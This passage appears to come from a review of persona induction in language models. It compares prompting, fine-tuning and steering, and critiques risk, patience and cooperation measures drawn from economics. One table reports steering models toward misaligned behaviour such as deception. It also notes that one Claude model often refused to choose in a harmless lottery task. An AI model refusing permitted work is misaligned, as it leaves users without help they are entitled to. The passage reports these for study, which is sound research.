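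The researchers took 12,159 pairs of opposing replies from an existing dataset and used DPO with rank-32 adapters to train a thinking variant and a feeling variant of each of four small models: Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 3B and Qwen2.5 7B. They compared these variants with the original models and with models given a one-line thinking or feeling prompt. The thinking prompt instructed the model to base decisions on "objective logic and consistency" and to apply the preference silently.

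Training and prompting both shifted the model's answers as intended on a 46-item questionnaire, but prompting had the larger effect. Without either, Llama 3.2 3B gave the feeling answer to 63.0% of items. Training towards feeling raised this to 82.6%, and a feeling prompt raised it to 93.5%.

Liu and colleagues next checked whether training had made the models less capable, since that alone might change their choices. They tested the models on school science questions, yes-or-no reading questions and arithmetic word problems. Of 24 changes in accuracy after training, 22 were smaller than 1.2 percentage points. The largest was a 2.25-point drop on the reading questions for the thinking variant of Llama 3.2 3B. Prompting sometimes lowered accuracy more, by up to 5.65 points on the science questions.

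The arithmetic results don't clearly show that training preserved the models' ability. For Llama 3.2 3B, the main scoring rule accepts a reply if any number in it matches the correct answer, and both trained variants get about 78%. When only the final number counts, the thinking variant gets 35% and the feeling variant 13%. It is unclear how much of this drop comes from training and how much from the way the model formats its answers. The original Qwen models solved only 12% and 16% of the problems, so any loss from training would be hard to detect.

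### What the trained models chose

The variants differed in many of the choice tasks, though by very different amounts. In the table, each cell gives the percentage for the untouched model, the thinking variant and the feeling variant, in that order:

| Model | Picks the lottery with more variable payoffs | Picks the machine with fewer past results | Asks for more information about a film |
|---|---|---|---|
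| Llama 3.2 3B | 54 / 51 / 70 | 74 / 84 / 31 | 21 / 6 / 75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49 / 47 / 70 | 21 / 38 / 3 | 36 / 20 / 84 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 71 / 68 / 75 | 49 / 58 / 40 | 87 / 82 / 92 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75 / 76 / 75 | 34 / 37 / 31 | 65 / 65 / 68 |

The lottery task used 1,764 choices between two gambles. Feeling training made both Llama models much more likely to pick the gamble with more variable payoffs, while Qwen2.5 7B showed no clear change. In the machine task, the model saw one past payout from machine A and three from machine B, then chose one to play. Picking the less familiar machine means accepting more uncertainty, perhaps to learn something. The feeling variants were more cautious in this task. In Llama 3.2 3B, the feeling variant picked the less familiar machine in 31.3% of cases, compared with 74.3% for the untouched model.

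A preference for one answer letter could account for some or all of why the same training made a model bolder with lotteries but more cautious with machines. In all four models and both tasks, feeling training moved answers towards B and thinking training moved them towards A. In the lottery task, the feeling variant of Llama 3.2 3B answered B in 91% of cases, compared with 58% for the untouched model and 38% for the thinking variant. In the machine task, the machine with more results was always B. Running both tasks again with the letters swapped would show whether the letters explain the difference.

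A smaller lottery test did use both option orders. Liu and colleagues first gave the models only the probabilities and payoffs, then added each gamble's average payoff, which can be calculated from those numbers. The original Llama 3.1 8B changed all of its choices, while the thinking variant changed 82.5% and the feeling variant 50.0%, so both kinds of training made the model less sensitive to the added figure.

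The bargaining test also balanced the option order. The model played a seller who could accept, counter, or leave, and the buyer offered between 40% and 90% of the asking price. In Llama 3.1 8B, the feeling variant left 26 percentage points more often than the thinking variant. Most of this gap came from thinking training, which made the model keep negotiating where the original model would have left. In Qwen2.5 3B, the gap was 19 points, mainly because feeling training made the model leave more often. The other two models showed no difference.

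Small differences like these can add up. In a longer version of the negotiation, a program answered the model's moves and the model could make up to three choices. The feeling variant of Qwen2.5 3B walked away from 48.2% of negotiations, the thinking variant from 0.3% and the original model from 7.4%. All the other models, trained or not, walked away from fewer than 2%.

The recommendation tasks put the model in the place of a customer. When someone recommended a film, the feeling variant asked for more information more often than the thinking variant in all four models, though the difference in Qwen2.5 7B could be chance. With travel offers, the thinking variant of Llama 3.2 3B accepted 39.0% and the feeling variant 18.8%. The other three models differed in the same direction, but not by a statistically significant amount. The answers were words such as "accept" and "ask", so a preference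 for the letter B cannot explain the results.

Some tasks could not have revealed a change in the target tendency. In 288 choices between an earlier and a later payment, both Llama models always took the earlier one, whatever their training, and Qwen2.5 7B almost always waited. A persona might have made these models slightly more patient or impatient without changing their choices.

Training also changed how well the models understood indirect replies, such as "I'd rather just go to bed" in answer to an invitation. In one task, the original Llama 3.2 3B labelled 24% of such replies unclear, the thinking variant 3% and the feeling variant 72%. Accuracy rose from 59% to 71% with thinking training and fell to 24% with feeling training. The ability checks did not detect this loss because none involved conversation.

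It is also uncertain whether these changes have much to do with feeling itself. Liu and colleagues trained three of the models on the other Myers-Briggs preferences too. The variants trained towards introversion, intuition and "perceiving" (a liking for keeping options open) also called more replies unclear and asked more questions about films than variants trained towards the opposite preferences. Because four different traits had the same effect, the replies in their datasets may share something, such as a hesitant style. The researchers trained each variant only once, so another run with the same data might give somewhat different numbers.

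### Opposing prompts

A trained persona would be of limited use if one contrary sentence could cancel it, so Liu and colleagues gave the feeling variants a thinking prompt and the thinking variants a feeling prompt. In the machine task, the feeling variant of Llama 3.2 3B chose the little-observed machine in 31.3% of cases without the thinking prompt and 66.3% with it. The original model chose that machine in 78.6% of cases under the same prompt. The prompt thus narrowed the gap between the two models from 43 percentage points to about 12.

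The effect of training persisted more in the film task than on the questionnaire. Under the thinking prompt, the feeling variant of the same model still asked for more information in 56.3% of film-task cases, compared with 10.1% for the untouched model. On the questionnaire, the prompt cut the variant's feeling answers from 82.6% to 10.9%, so the model described itself as a thinker but kept much of its feeling-trained behaviour.

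In the lottery task, an opposing prompt reversed the effect of training. With the thinking prompt, the feeling variant's share of more variable gambles fell from 69.7% to 24.4%, far below the untouched model's 54.5%. The thinking persona itself does not seem to explain the drop, because the thinking prompt lowered the untouched model's share to 22.9% and the feeling prompt lowered it to 23.0%. Apparently, any instruction about personality made this model choose steadier gambles. A study that used only the thinking prompt would have wrongly attributed this effect to the thinking persona.

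Liu and colleagues classify the effect of training as retained under an opposing prompt in 102 of 138 comparisons (73.9%). They count a result as retained if training and the prompt together moved choices in the same direction as training alone, but also if training alone changed nothing or no change remained once the prompt was added. About a quarter of the 102 are no-change cases, so the figure overstates how often training survived. Without them, the share is roughly two-thirds, compared with the half expected if directions were random. Training can outweigh an opposing prompt, sometimes by a wide margin, but a developer cannot assume that it will for a particular task.

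### Comparing the three methods

Comparisons of prompting and steering disagree about which is stronger, partly because personas differ in what they require. Bas and Novak sorted their 50 behaviours into five categories and had GPT-4.1 score how well each reply showed the target. They name fine-tuning as a third method but report results only for prompting and steering. These are the average scores for Llama 3.1 8B in four of the categories:

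| Target | Prompting | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 87.9 | 90.8 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 69.4 | 71.3 |
| Social types, such as a pirate or a vegan advocate | 88.7 | 67.1 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 89.1 | 51.4 |

Steering matched prompting when the target was a general disposition, but did much worse when the persona needed facts or a distinctive vocabulary. A steering vector can make a model sound more anxious, but it can't supply a biography. This suggests using steering for a character who is simply cautious, and a prompt for one with a specific history, such as a widow from Ohio whose family shop failed.

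Steering also made responses less coherent and less relevant to the question than prompting did. Averaged over all trials, coherence was 49 out of 100 with steering and about 88 with prompts, and relevance was 44 with steering and about 80 with prompts. Bas and Novak steered at a single layer and tried steering strengths well beyond the useful range, so careful tuning might avoid some of this loss.

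Blas and colleagues tuned the strength of steering before comparing it with prompting. They asked 14 models what they would do in everyday situations, such as seeing children throw stones at a tied-up dog, and used classifiers to score the written answers for Big Five traits. At its best strength, a mean-difference vector beat an established prompting method in 11 models, by 3.6% to 16.4%. Combining a prompt with a vector worked better than either alone in 13 models. Earlier studies may have underrated steering because they tried too few strengths. However, the classifiers were trained on the same statements used to produce the vectors, which may have given steering an advantage.

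Handa, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Personality as a Probe for LLM Evaluation*, compared all three methods in Gemma 2 2B, and prompting and training in Llama 3 8B. Their prompts contained example answers for all five traits. For training, they used rank-64 adapters and ordinary examples of replies high in the trait, without rejected ones. A classifier then scored how often the replies showed the target trait, on a scale from 0 to 1. To measure loss of ability, they used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and GAIA, a set of practical tasks for assistants. Averaged over the five traits, the changes were as follows:

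| Model and method | Trait score | MMLU, percentage points | GAIA, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, prompting | +0.69 | −7 | +8 |
| Gemma 2 2B, training | +0.74 | −7 | −6 |
| Gemma 2 2B, steering | +0.39 | −26 | −7 |
| Llama 3 8B, prompting | +0.65 | −2 | −2 |
| Llama 3 8B, training | +0.75 | −1 | +2 |

Training had a slightly larger effect than prompting on average, and the difference came mainly from agreeableness. In Llama 3 8B, prompting raised agreeableness by 0.32 and training raised it by 0.95. Openness hardly changed under any method, perhaps because the models were already open. The classifier and the training examples came from the same earlier project, so the scores may favour training.

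Handa and colleagues conclude that training reduces a model's abilities more than prompting does. Their averages support this for GAIA in Gemma, but not for MMLU or for Llama, where neither method did much harm. Steering did clearer damage. A vector for agreeableness lowered Gemma's MMLU score by 45 percentage points, and one for conscientiousness lowered it by 43. Losses that large make any change in the model's choices hard to interpret, since it may no longer understand the task. In Gemma, training and steering also shifted scores for social bias more than prompting did. The researchers ran each benchmark only once and used only parts of some, so small differences in the scores mean little.

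*Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) also found that the effect of Big Five vectors depended strongly on context, and judged training more reliable for broad use. Nearly all of these comparisons are based on written replies. SPACE scores choices but doesn't include steering, so the ranking of methods could be different for behavioural tendencies. It could also be different for larger models, because none of the trained or steered models in the SPACE, Bas and Novak, or Handa studies had more than 8 billion parameters (individual weights).

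For someone choosing a method, the practical differences are often easier to judge than the differences in strength:

| | Prompting | Training | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Access needed** | Permission to send text to the model | The weights, or a provider's training service | The activations while the model runs, which usually means an open model |
| **Strength** | Strong in self-description and writing; uneven in choices | Similar or somewhat stronger in writing; large effects on choices in some small models and almost none in others | Can match or beat prompting for general traits at a well-chosen dose; weak for characters that need facts |
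| **Persistence** | Lasts while the text is in the prompt; later instructions can override it | Present in every conversation; opposing prompts weaken it and sometimes reverse it | Lasts while the vector is switched on |
| **Cost** | A few more words to process in each request | Often thousands of examples, plus computing time; SPACE took about 98 hours on one high-end processor, including failed runs | A few hundred examples or more, then a search for the right layer and dose |
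| **Reversibility** | Delete the text | Detach the adapter, or go back to a saved copy if it was merged | Set the dose to zero |

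## Measuring the change in choices: risk and patience

To test whether a persona changes a model's decisions, researchers need a task in which being cautious or patient means giving something up, and a number that summarises the model's choices under each persona. Economists have long used such tasks with people, and researchers now give them to language models almost unchanged.

### The Holt and Laury lottery list

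In 2002 the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury published a list of ten decisions, each between a safer lottery A and a riskier lottery B. A always pays $2.00 or $1.60, and B always pays $3.85 or $0.10. Only the chance of the higher prize changes, rising in steps of 10 percentage points from 10% in decision 1 to 100% in decision 10.

A lottery's expected value is its average payoff over many plays. To calculate it, multiply each prize by its probability and add the results. In decision 4, A is worth 0.4 × $2.00 + 0.6 × $1.60 = $1.76, and B is worth 0.4 × $3.85 + 0.6 × $0.10 = $1.60. One decision later, B is ahead:

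| Decision | Chance of the higher prize | Expected value of A | Expected value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $1.64 | $0.475 |
| 3 | 30% | $1.72 | $1.225 |
| 4 | 40% | $1.76 | $1.60 |
| 5 | 50% | $1.80 | $1.975 |
| 7 | 70% | $1.88 | $2.725 |
| 10 | 100% | $2.00 | $3.85 |

A risk-neutral chooser, who cares only about expected value, therefore picks A four times and then switches to B. Someone who still picks A in decision 7 is risk-averse, giving up about 85 cents of expected value for safety. Someone who already picks B in decision 3 is risk-seeking, giving up about 50 cents for a chance at $3.85. The usual score is the number of safe choices, where four means risk-neutral, more than four risk-averse, and fewer than four risk-seeking. Decision 10 is a comprehension check, because B then pays $3.85 for certain and A only $2.00.

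*A Non-Parametric Test of Risk Aversion* (2023) calls this list the "gold standard" for measuring risk attitudes, but disputes what the number of safe choices shows. The standard interpretation assumes that a particular family of curves describes how people value money. With other curves, a person who is averse to some risks and drawn to others could make any number of safe choices. This criticism matters less when comparing two personas, since both face the same list. But if a persona adds three safe choices, that only shows an effect on choices between lotteries of this kind. Other tasks are needed to show a general change in risk aversion.

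### Turning choices into a persona effect

Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Risk-taking AI-Assistants suitably represent entities*, gave the list to language models under a cautious and a daring persona. They summarised the difference in an index called the manipulability of risk aversion, or MoRA. Write each safe choice as 1 and each risky one as 0, so that a run with seven safe choices becomes 1111111000. Averaging the runs under a persona gives the share of safe choices at each of the ten decisions. The index is the distance between the two sets of averages:

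$$\text{MoRA} = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{10}(c_k - d_k)^2}$$

Here $c_k$ is the share of safe choices at decision $k$ under the cautious persona, and $d_k$ is the share under the daring one.

Suppose a model always makes 7 safe choices when given a cautious persona and 2 when given a daring one. The two patterns differ by 1 at five decisions, so the index is $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.24. A second model that makes 2 safe choices as the cautious persona and 7 as the daring one also gets 2.24, because squaring removes the minus signs. The index therefore rates the two models as equally responsive, even though a user who asked the second for caution would get riskier choices.

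The repair is to keep the sign. Take the average number of safe choices under the cautious persona and subtract the average under the daring one:

$$\Delta = \bar{n}_{\text{cautious}} - \bar{n}_{\text{daring}}$$

The obedient model now scores +5, the contrary one −5, and a model that ignores its persona 0.

The signed difference also avoids a less obvious distortion in MoRA. For example, two models might always make 4 safe choices with a daring persona. With a cautious persona, the first always makes 5, while the second makes 4 in half of its runs and 8 in the rest. The average shift is 1 for the first model and 2 for the second, but MoRA is 1 for both.

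For a single choice, the natural measure is the probability of the safe option. Differences in percentage points can mislead when a model almost always picks the same option, so researchers often use log-odds instead. The odds of an option are its probability divided by the probability of the alternative. The log-odds effect of a persona pair is

$$\ln\frac{p_c}{1-p_c} - \ln\frac{p_d}{1-p_d}$$

where $p_c$ and $p_d$ are the probabilities of a safe choice under the cautious and daring personas. If they are 80% and 30%, the odds are 4 and 0.43, their logarithms are 1.39 and −0.85, and the effect is 2.23. Undoing the logarithm gives 9.3, so the cautious persona makes the odds of a safe choice 9.3 times as high. Swapping the two probabilities gives −2.23.

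Suppose a model picks the safe option 99.9% of the time when cautious and 98% when daring. The gap is less than two percentage points, but the odds of a safe choice fall from 999 to 49, an effect of 3.0 in log-odds. Sampling would often miss this shift, because the daring model has about an even chance of picking the safe option every time in 35 runs. But a shift this small in percentage points makes little difference to a user, so a report should also include the probabilities.

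With an open model there is no need to sample at all. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, have the model answer with a single letter and read the score that it computes for each letter before choosing. The probability of a letter is proportional to the exponential of its score divided by the temperature, a setting that controls randomness. For two options this reduces to

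$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \frac{u_A - u_B}{\tau}$$

where $u$ is a letter's score and $\tau$ is the temperature. If A scores 12.4 and B scores 11.0 at a temperature of 1, the log-odds are 1.4, and the model picks A about 80% of the time that it picks either. The price of this precision is that the model must answer at once, and one that reasons first might choose differently. For closed models, Buchanan and Foster estimate the same quantities from repeated answers.

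### Cautious and daring personas in ten models

The risk study by Mazyaki and colleagues appeared in October 2025. It covered two models from each of five companies: GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini from OpenAI, Grok-3 and Grok-3-mini from xAI, DeepSeek-chat and DeepSeek-reasoner, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B from Meta, and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Gemma 3 27B from Google. Each model had 35 trials per persona. The same team's patience study, from a month earlier, used a similar set of personas. All of them open with "In all subsequent answers" and are only a sentence or a few long:

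| What the persona describes | Content of the text | Used for |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to risk | "a highly cautious and risk-avoiding individual", or "an adventure-seeking individual who loves to take risks" | Risk |
| Attitude to time | The model needs to be "future-oriented", or "present-oriented" | Patience |
| Identity | A man; a woman; an AI agent or assistant; a human being who must forget that it is an AI model | Both |
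| Place | A human living in the USA, or in Europe | Both |
| Place | A human living in Iran | Patience |
| Circumstances | A human living through a national disaster, with scarce resources and an uncertain future | Both |
| Office | A finance minister | Both |

The patience study had one more condition, which told the model to think step by step without showing the steps.

In the risk task, the model saw all ten decisions at once and returned one number, the first decision at which it would choose B. An answer of 5 means four safe choices. This format takes little compute, but the model makes one choice where a person would make ten, so it cannot show confusion by switching back to A further down the list. The safe lottery was always A and the rows always came in the same order, so a model that habitually answered "5" would look risk-neutral. The task also asked for a simulated process in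 which "the AI" chooses, which fits badly with a human persona.

Choices shifted in most of the models, and Mazyaki and colleagues describe eight of the ten as highly manipulable. The exceptions were DeepSeek-chat, which took more risk when the prompt told it to avoid risk, and Llama 3.1 8B, whose answers were close to the human average in most conditions, whatever its persona. Llama 3.1 8B also returned 138 unusable answers in 450 requests. The GPT models mostly stayed near risk neutrality. Their explanations, when requested, were based on B having the higher expected value from decision 5 onwards.

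Mazyaki and colleagues are inconsistent about which model did worst. They first say that DeepSeek-chat had the lowest manipulability on "an ordinary distance", then that Llama 3.1 8B performed worst on a Euclidean distance, and they cite the same chart for both. A Euclidean distance is the ordinary kind, so the two statements cannot both be right. The missing sign may explain the confusion, because a model whose choices hardly change comes last on an unsigned index, while one whose choices change in the wrong direction comes last on a signed index. They do note that the difference between the personas is not always positive, and they recommend exploring other metrics.

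They also measured how far each model's choices were from those of Holt and Laury's human participants, averaging over the runs with no persona and with the human, male and female personas. Meta's models came closest, followed by DeepSeek's, Google's, OpenAI's and xAI's. One of Meta's two models was the Llama that barely responded to its persona, so closeness to the human average is weak evidence that a model will act out a particular person's attitude.

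When given gender personas, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-reasoner chose more cautiously as a woman than as a man. Grok-3 may have done the reverse, the Llama models varied, and the GPT models' choices did not change. Mazyaki and colleagues count the extra caution as a success because women make safer choices on average in many human studies. That may be right for simulating a population, but an assistant that behaved this way would manage a woman's savings more cautiously because of her sex, whatever her own preference.

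Mazyaki and colleagues report no significance tests for these differences, so it is hard to know which ones to believe. If the number of safe choices varied from run to run with a standard deviation of 1.5, then with 35 runs per persona, the 95% margin of error on the signed difference would be about 0.7 of a safe choice. The shift between a cautious and a daring persona could easily exceed that, but the gap between a male and a female persona might not.

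### Patience and the discount factor

A discount factor measures how much someone values a later payment relative to an earlier one. If someone is indifferent between $80 now and $100 in a year, their discount factor for that year is 0.8. The closer the factor is to 1, the more patient the person is.

The patience study by Mazyaki and colleagues used eight questions, each a choice between two payments. Option B was always 20 cents in four weeks. Option A paid out in one week, starting at 20 cents and falling by a cent per question to 13 cents. The model returned the number of the first question at which it would choose B. An answer of 5 means that it would take 17 cents early over 20 cents late, but would wait rather than take 16 cents, so its discount factor for the extra three weeks is between 0.80 and 0.85. The researchers put the ends of their scale at 0.95 and 0.62, so the largest possible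 shift between a future-oriented and a present-oriented persona is 0.33.

The experiment covered twelve models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-nano, two Qwen3 models from Alibaba, and the eight models from xAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Google that were later used in the risk study. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini came near the maximum shift. Both also chose later payments when told to act as a finance minister or as an AI, and earlier ones in a national disaster. Grok-3 and Gemma gave the same answer in every trial, so the personas had no effect on their choices.

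GPT-4o became less patient under the future-oriented persona, the opposite of the expected change. However, its answers were scattered, and Mazyaki and colleagues compare models of this kind to random number generators. Without a significance test, the reversal could be due to chance variation in sampling.

Giving a model the persona of a human in Iran, Europe or the USA did not make its choices more or less patient, even in the two models that followed the other personas. On risk, *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) compared the lottery choices of GPT-4o and o1-mini with those of survey respondents from four places. The models were generally more risk-averse than the respondents and reproduced the differences between places poorly, but their simulated risk attitudes changed when the prompt was in Chinese instead of English.

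Both models that shifted strongly on patience can reason before they answer. The others had to answer with a number immediately, which may have left them no chance to work out what "future-oriented" implies for a list of payments in cents. That explanation is untested, and most models shifted in the risk task without reasoning first.

The small stakes are a serious weakness of this task. At most 7 cents depend on any answer, and people discount small amounts more steeply than large ones. The list also covers an odd range of discount factors. The patient end is 0.95 over three weeks, which compounds to about 0.41 over a year, so even someone who gives the most patient answer might value a dollar due next year at only 41 cents. Anyone with ordinary patience would switch at the second question, and a persona could make them even more patient without changing their answer.

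The two studies differ too much to support the conclusion that personas affect risk more easily than patience. The risk study replaced GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-nano with two newer GPT models and left out Qwen, so we can't tell whether GPT-4o, which reversed on patience, would also have reversed on risk. The risk personas name the behaviour, while "future-oriented" is more open to interpretation. The indices also differ, since the patience study subtracts one average discount factor from the other, which keeps the sign.

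### Newer models and the lottery task

Newer models have superseded all of those in the two studies, and their default behaviour is different. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) had models choose in a game between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens. They estimated each model's certainty equivalent, the sure amount it treats as equal to the gamble. This was 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which they treat as perfect risk neutrality in this set-up. Newer models also generally gave steadier answers when the researchers swapped the options or changed the reply format, probably because they calculate the expected value and choose accordingly. In a separate test of four current models, most rewordings and irrelevant details barely affected three of them.

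Claude Opus 5 was an exception because it was more risk-averse and more sensitive to context. Swapping the order of the options moved its certainty equivalent by 0.95 tokens, compared with zero for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6. Claude Opus 5.5 was even more cautious and often refused to choose. A persona study on such a model has to count refusals separately, because dropping them could remove the runs in which the persona was most cautious.

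These are measurements of default behaviour, so they do not show how much a persona can change a current model's choices. They suggest that a lottery with stated odds is a hard test of a persona's effect, because a model may solve it as arithmetic whatever its persona. The same persona might still affect the model's advice on a house purchase, where nobody knows the odds.

The trend towards neutrality may not extend to other ways of presenting risk. Buchanan and Foster described investments by their expected return and standard deviation, for example a 5% return with a standard deviation of 10% against a 12% return with a standard deviation of 20%. No single calculation settles the answer in this format, and the models had to reply with one letter. All twelve models were risk-averse by default, to different degrees. Buchanan and Foster also trained an open model to have preset levels of risk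 aversion, and its choices closely matched the targets, which suggests that training can set risk aversion with some precision.

### Big Five personas and money

A persona can affect a model's risk-taking without mentioning risk. In *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour*, Hartley, Hamill and colleagues (2025) used the graded adjectives of Serapio-García and colleagues to set a model's openness, the Big Five trait most closely linked to risk-taking in people. They then gave the model 56 gambles and, for each one with a positive expected value, asked for the smallest sum it would accept instead of playing. They ran each condition 15 times.

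From the answers they fitted an exponent, alpha, that describes how the model values gains. It does the same job as the risk parameter theta in the foraging game. Leaving aside their separate adjustment for distorted probabilities, a 50% chance of $100 is worth $50 at an alpha of 1, $25 at 0.5, and $71 at 2. If openness makes a model bolder, alpha should rise with the prompted level:

| Model | Rank correlation between openness and alpha |
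|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.52 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | +0.41 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +0.22 (not significant) |
| GPT-4o mini | +0.06 (not significant) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | −0.17 (not significant) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −0.33 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | −0.51 |

The same adjectives made GPT-4o bolder and Gemini 1.5 Flash more cautious. An index that ignored the direction of the change would have given the two models similar scores for responsiveness.

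The correlations measure how consistently alpha rises or falls, not by how much. Claude 3 Sonnet went from risk-averse at low openness to risk-seeking at high openness. GPT-4o became less risk-averse but never risk-seeking for gains, even at the highest level. The other four traits had no significant correlation with GPT-4o's alpha, although studies of people link all of them to risk-taking. A Big Five profile is therefore an unreliable way to set a model's attitude to risk, at least in models of that generation. Hartley and colleagues did not include a condition with randomly assigned traits, so some of the effect might come from having any personality description in the prompt.

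An earlier experiment had given a more encouraging picture. Borman, Pizzato and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLM Personas Dream of Bull Markets?*, gave GPT-4 personas with every combination of low, medium and high on the five traits, 243 in all. Each persona had $1,000 to invest in one of five companies and could research them first:

| Company | Return if it succeeds | Chance of losing everything | Expected value of $1,000 |
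|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 5% | 10% | $945 |
| Platinum | 35% | 30% | $945 |
| Emerald | 89% | 50% | $945 |
| Ruby (eco-conscious) | 25% | 30% | $875 |
| Sapphire (new technology) | 80% | 60% | $720 |

Diamond, Platinum and Emerald have the same expected value, so a preference among them must come from something else, such as attitude to risk. The researchers counted Emerald and Sapphire as risky. Risky investments became more common with higher openness and extraversion, and less common with higher agreeableness, conscientiousness and neuroticism, as research on people would predict.

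The design has weaknesses. Every company loses money on average and the personas cannot keep their cash, so a sensible investor has no good option. Sapphire is described as a "cutting edge" company, so an open-minded persona might choose it for its novelty, regardless of risk. The prompt also tells the model to make every action fit the listed traits, which encourages it to produce the behavior the experimenters expect. The study is now mainly of historical interest, but holding expected value constant while varying risk is still a good idea.

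### Time preference inside a model

Later work on patience has examined the model's internals. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They found that the parts affecting its choices between short-term and long-term options were in the middle and upper layers, and then steered the model at those layers with a vector for long-term thinking. The vector targets the same tendency as a "future-oriented" prompt, but it is not a persona because it has no character or history.

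Without steering, the model's log-odds of choosing the long-term option over the short-term one were 0.17. Steering at the best layer and dose raised them by 1.22 to 1.39, which makes the odds of the long-term option about 3.4 times as high. For a single choice, the probability would rise from 54% to 80%. A slightly larger dose made the model's text worse. The layer from which the researchers could best read the preference was a poor place to steer, so finding a tendency in a model's activations does not guarantee control over it.

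Without steering, models were more patient than people. The researchers valued a payment $A$ due in $D$ days at $A/(1+kD)$ today, where $k$ is the discount rate. For people, $k$ was about 0.013, so $100 due in 30 days was worth $72 today. For the models, $k$ was below 0.005, so the same payment was worth at least $87.

But a low discount rate does not mean that a model reasons well about time. In another test, Qwen3-4B chose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years, with a deadline of one to five years. Only the six-month option could pay out in time, yet the model chose the ten-year option in 47% to 53% of cases. The rate was close to 50% because the model's answers depended heavily on the order of the options, and the effects of the two orders cancelled out in the average. Of 30 models tested, only commercial ones such as the Claude family and GPT-5.4 avoided the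 option that would pay out too late at least 95% of the time.

*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tested whether models choose to wait more often when the premium for waiting is larger and less often when the delay is longer, as an orderly chooser would. Most showed no such pattern, including several that reason before answering. One can still calculate a discount factor from such a model's switch point in a list, but it may not predict the model's next choice. A persona study on patience should therefore vary both the premium and the delay before it interprets a shift.

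### A checklist for persona tests

These invented results for the lottery list, with 35 runs per condition, show why two personas are not enough:

| Persona | Average number of safe choices |
|---|---|
| None | 4.0 |
| Punctual | 5.0 |
| Cautious | 7.0 |
| Daring | 3.5 |

The signed difference between the cautious and daring personas is +3.5 safe choices, of which the cautious persona accounts for 3.0. The daring persona lowers the number of safe choices by only 0.5 from the baseline, which is within the margin of error of 0.7 calculated earlier. The punctual persona adds one safe choice even though punctuality has nothing to do with lotteries, so perhaps a third of the cautious persona's increase comes from having any persona at all.

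A test that can detect these problems includes the following:

- **A baseline without a persona.** Default attitudes to risk differ between models. In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) found across 50 models that training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty increased risk aversion, and that this caution persisted against prompts. Where a model is cautious by default, a daring persona may have more to overcome than a cautious one, so report the shift from the baseline for each.
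- **Both poles, with everything else equal.** *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) shows what goes wrong otherwise. Its poor persona gambled in sessions 34 times as long as those of its rich one. But the rich persona's prompt told GPT-4.1 to avoid unnecessary risk, and the poor persona's prompt told it to take calculated risks. The effect of poverty is impossible to separate from the effect of the instruction.
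- **An unrelated persona as a control.** *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) pairs its risk personas with users who are punctual or attentive to detail, and adds that no other preferences are specified. Such a control would have exposed the effect that Liu and colleagues found in Llama 3.2 3B, where thinking and feeling prompts both led to steadier gambles. Kocielnik and colleagues apply the same logic to steering, comparing each vector's effect on card and balloon games with that of random vectors.
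- **Shuffled option order.** Put the safe or early option first in half of the runs, swap the letters as well, and report each order separately before averaging. Buchanan and Foster found that moving an option can change the value a model gives it, and that this matters most when the model is close to indifferent.
- **Repeated runs, with a margin of error.** When Mazyaki and colleagues repeated the patience list in a conversation with a DeepSeek model, its switch point went from question 7 to question 5. That alone changes the discount factor by about 0.10, almost a third of the largest shift the list can register.

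## Generosity, cooperation and fairness in economic games

Unlike caution and patience, generosity and fairness involve a second player who gains or loses from the choice, so researchers test them with a small set of two-player games that economists have used for decades to study people.

### The four games

| Game | Example payoffs | Selfish play | Generous play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator game | One player divides $100, and the other has no say | Keep everything | Give $50, or more |
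| Ultimatum game | One player offers a share of 100 coins; if the other refuses, both get nothing | Offer 1 coin; accept any offer above zero | Offer about 50 |
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Both cooperate: $5 each. Both defect: $3 each. Otherwise the defector gets $7 and the cooperator nothing | Defect whenever it pays | Cooperate, even at a cost |
| Split or steal | Both split: 3 points each. Both steal: 1 each. Otherwise the stealer gets 5 and the splitter nothing | Steal whenever it pays | Split, even at a cost |

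The dictator game is the cleanest test of generosity because the giver gains nothing by giving. In the ultimatum game, even a selfish player may offer 50 coins if they expect a lower offer to be refused. The second player's choice is easier to interpret, because someone who turns down 20 coins is giving up that money to punish unfairness.

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting always earns more than cooperating. It earns $7 instead of $5 against a cooperator, and $3 instead of nothing against a defector. Cooperating can earn more when the game is repeated with a partner who plays tit for tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's previous move. Over six rounds with this partner, a player who always defects earns $22 and one who always cooperates earns $30. A selfish player does best by cooperating five times and defecting in the last round, which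 earns $32. A high cooperation rate is therefore weak evidence of generosity unless the partner never cooperates. Split or steal has the same structure with different payoffs.

### Naming a disposition: GPT-3.5

*The machine psychology of cooperation* (Phelps and Russell, 2025) was an early large test of social personas, but it is now mainly of historical interest because it used three 2023 versions of GPT-3.5. It tested three characters for each of four dispositions, including a "selfless philanthropist" and a "ruthless equities trader", against a control group with a neutral line or none. Horton and colleagues had earlier used one-line personas in dictator games, such as "You only care about fairness between players", which is close to an instruction for playing the game. Phelps and Russell's character descriptions don't mention payoffs, so the model had to infer what a philanthropist would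 do.

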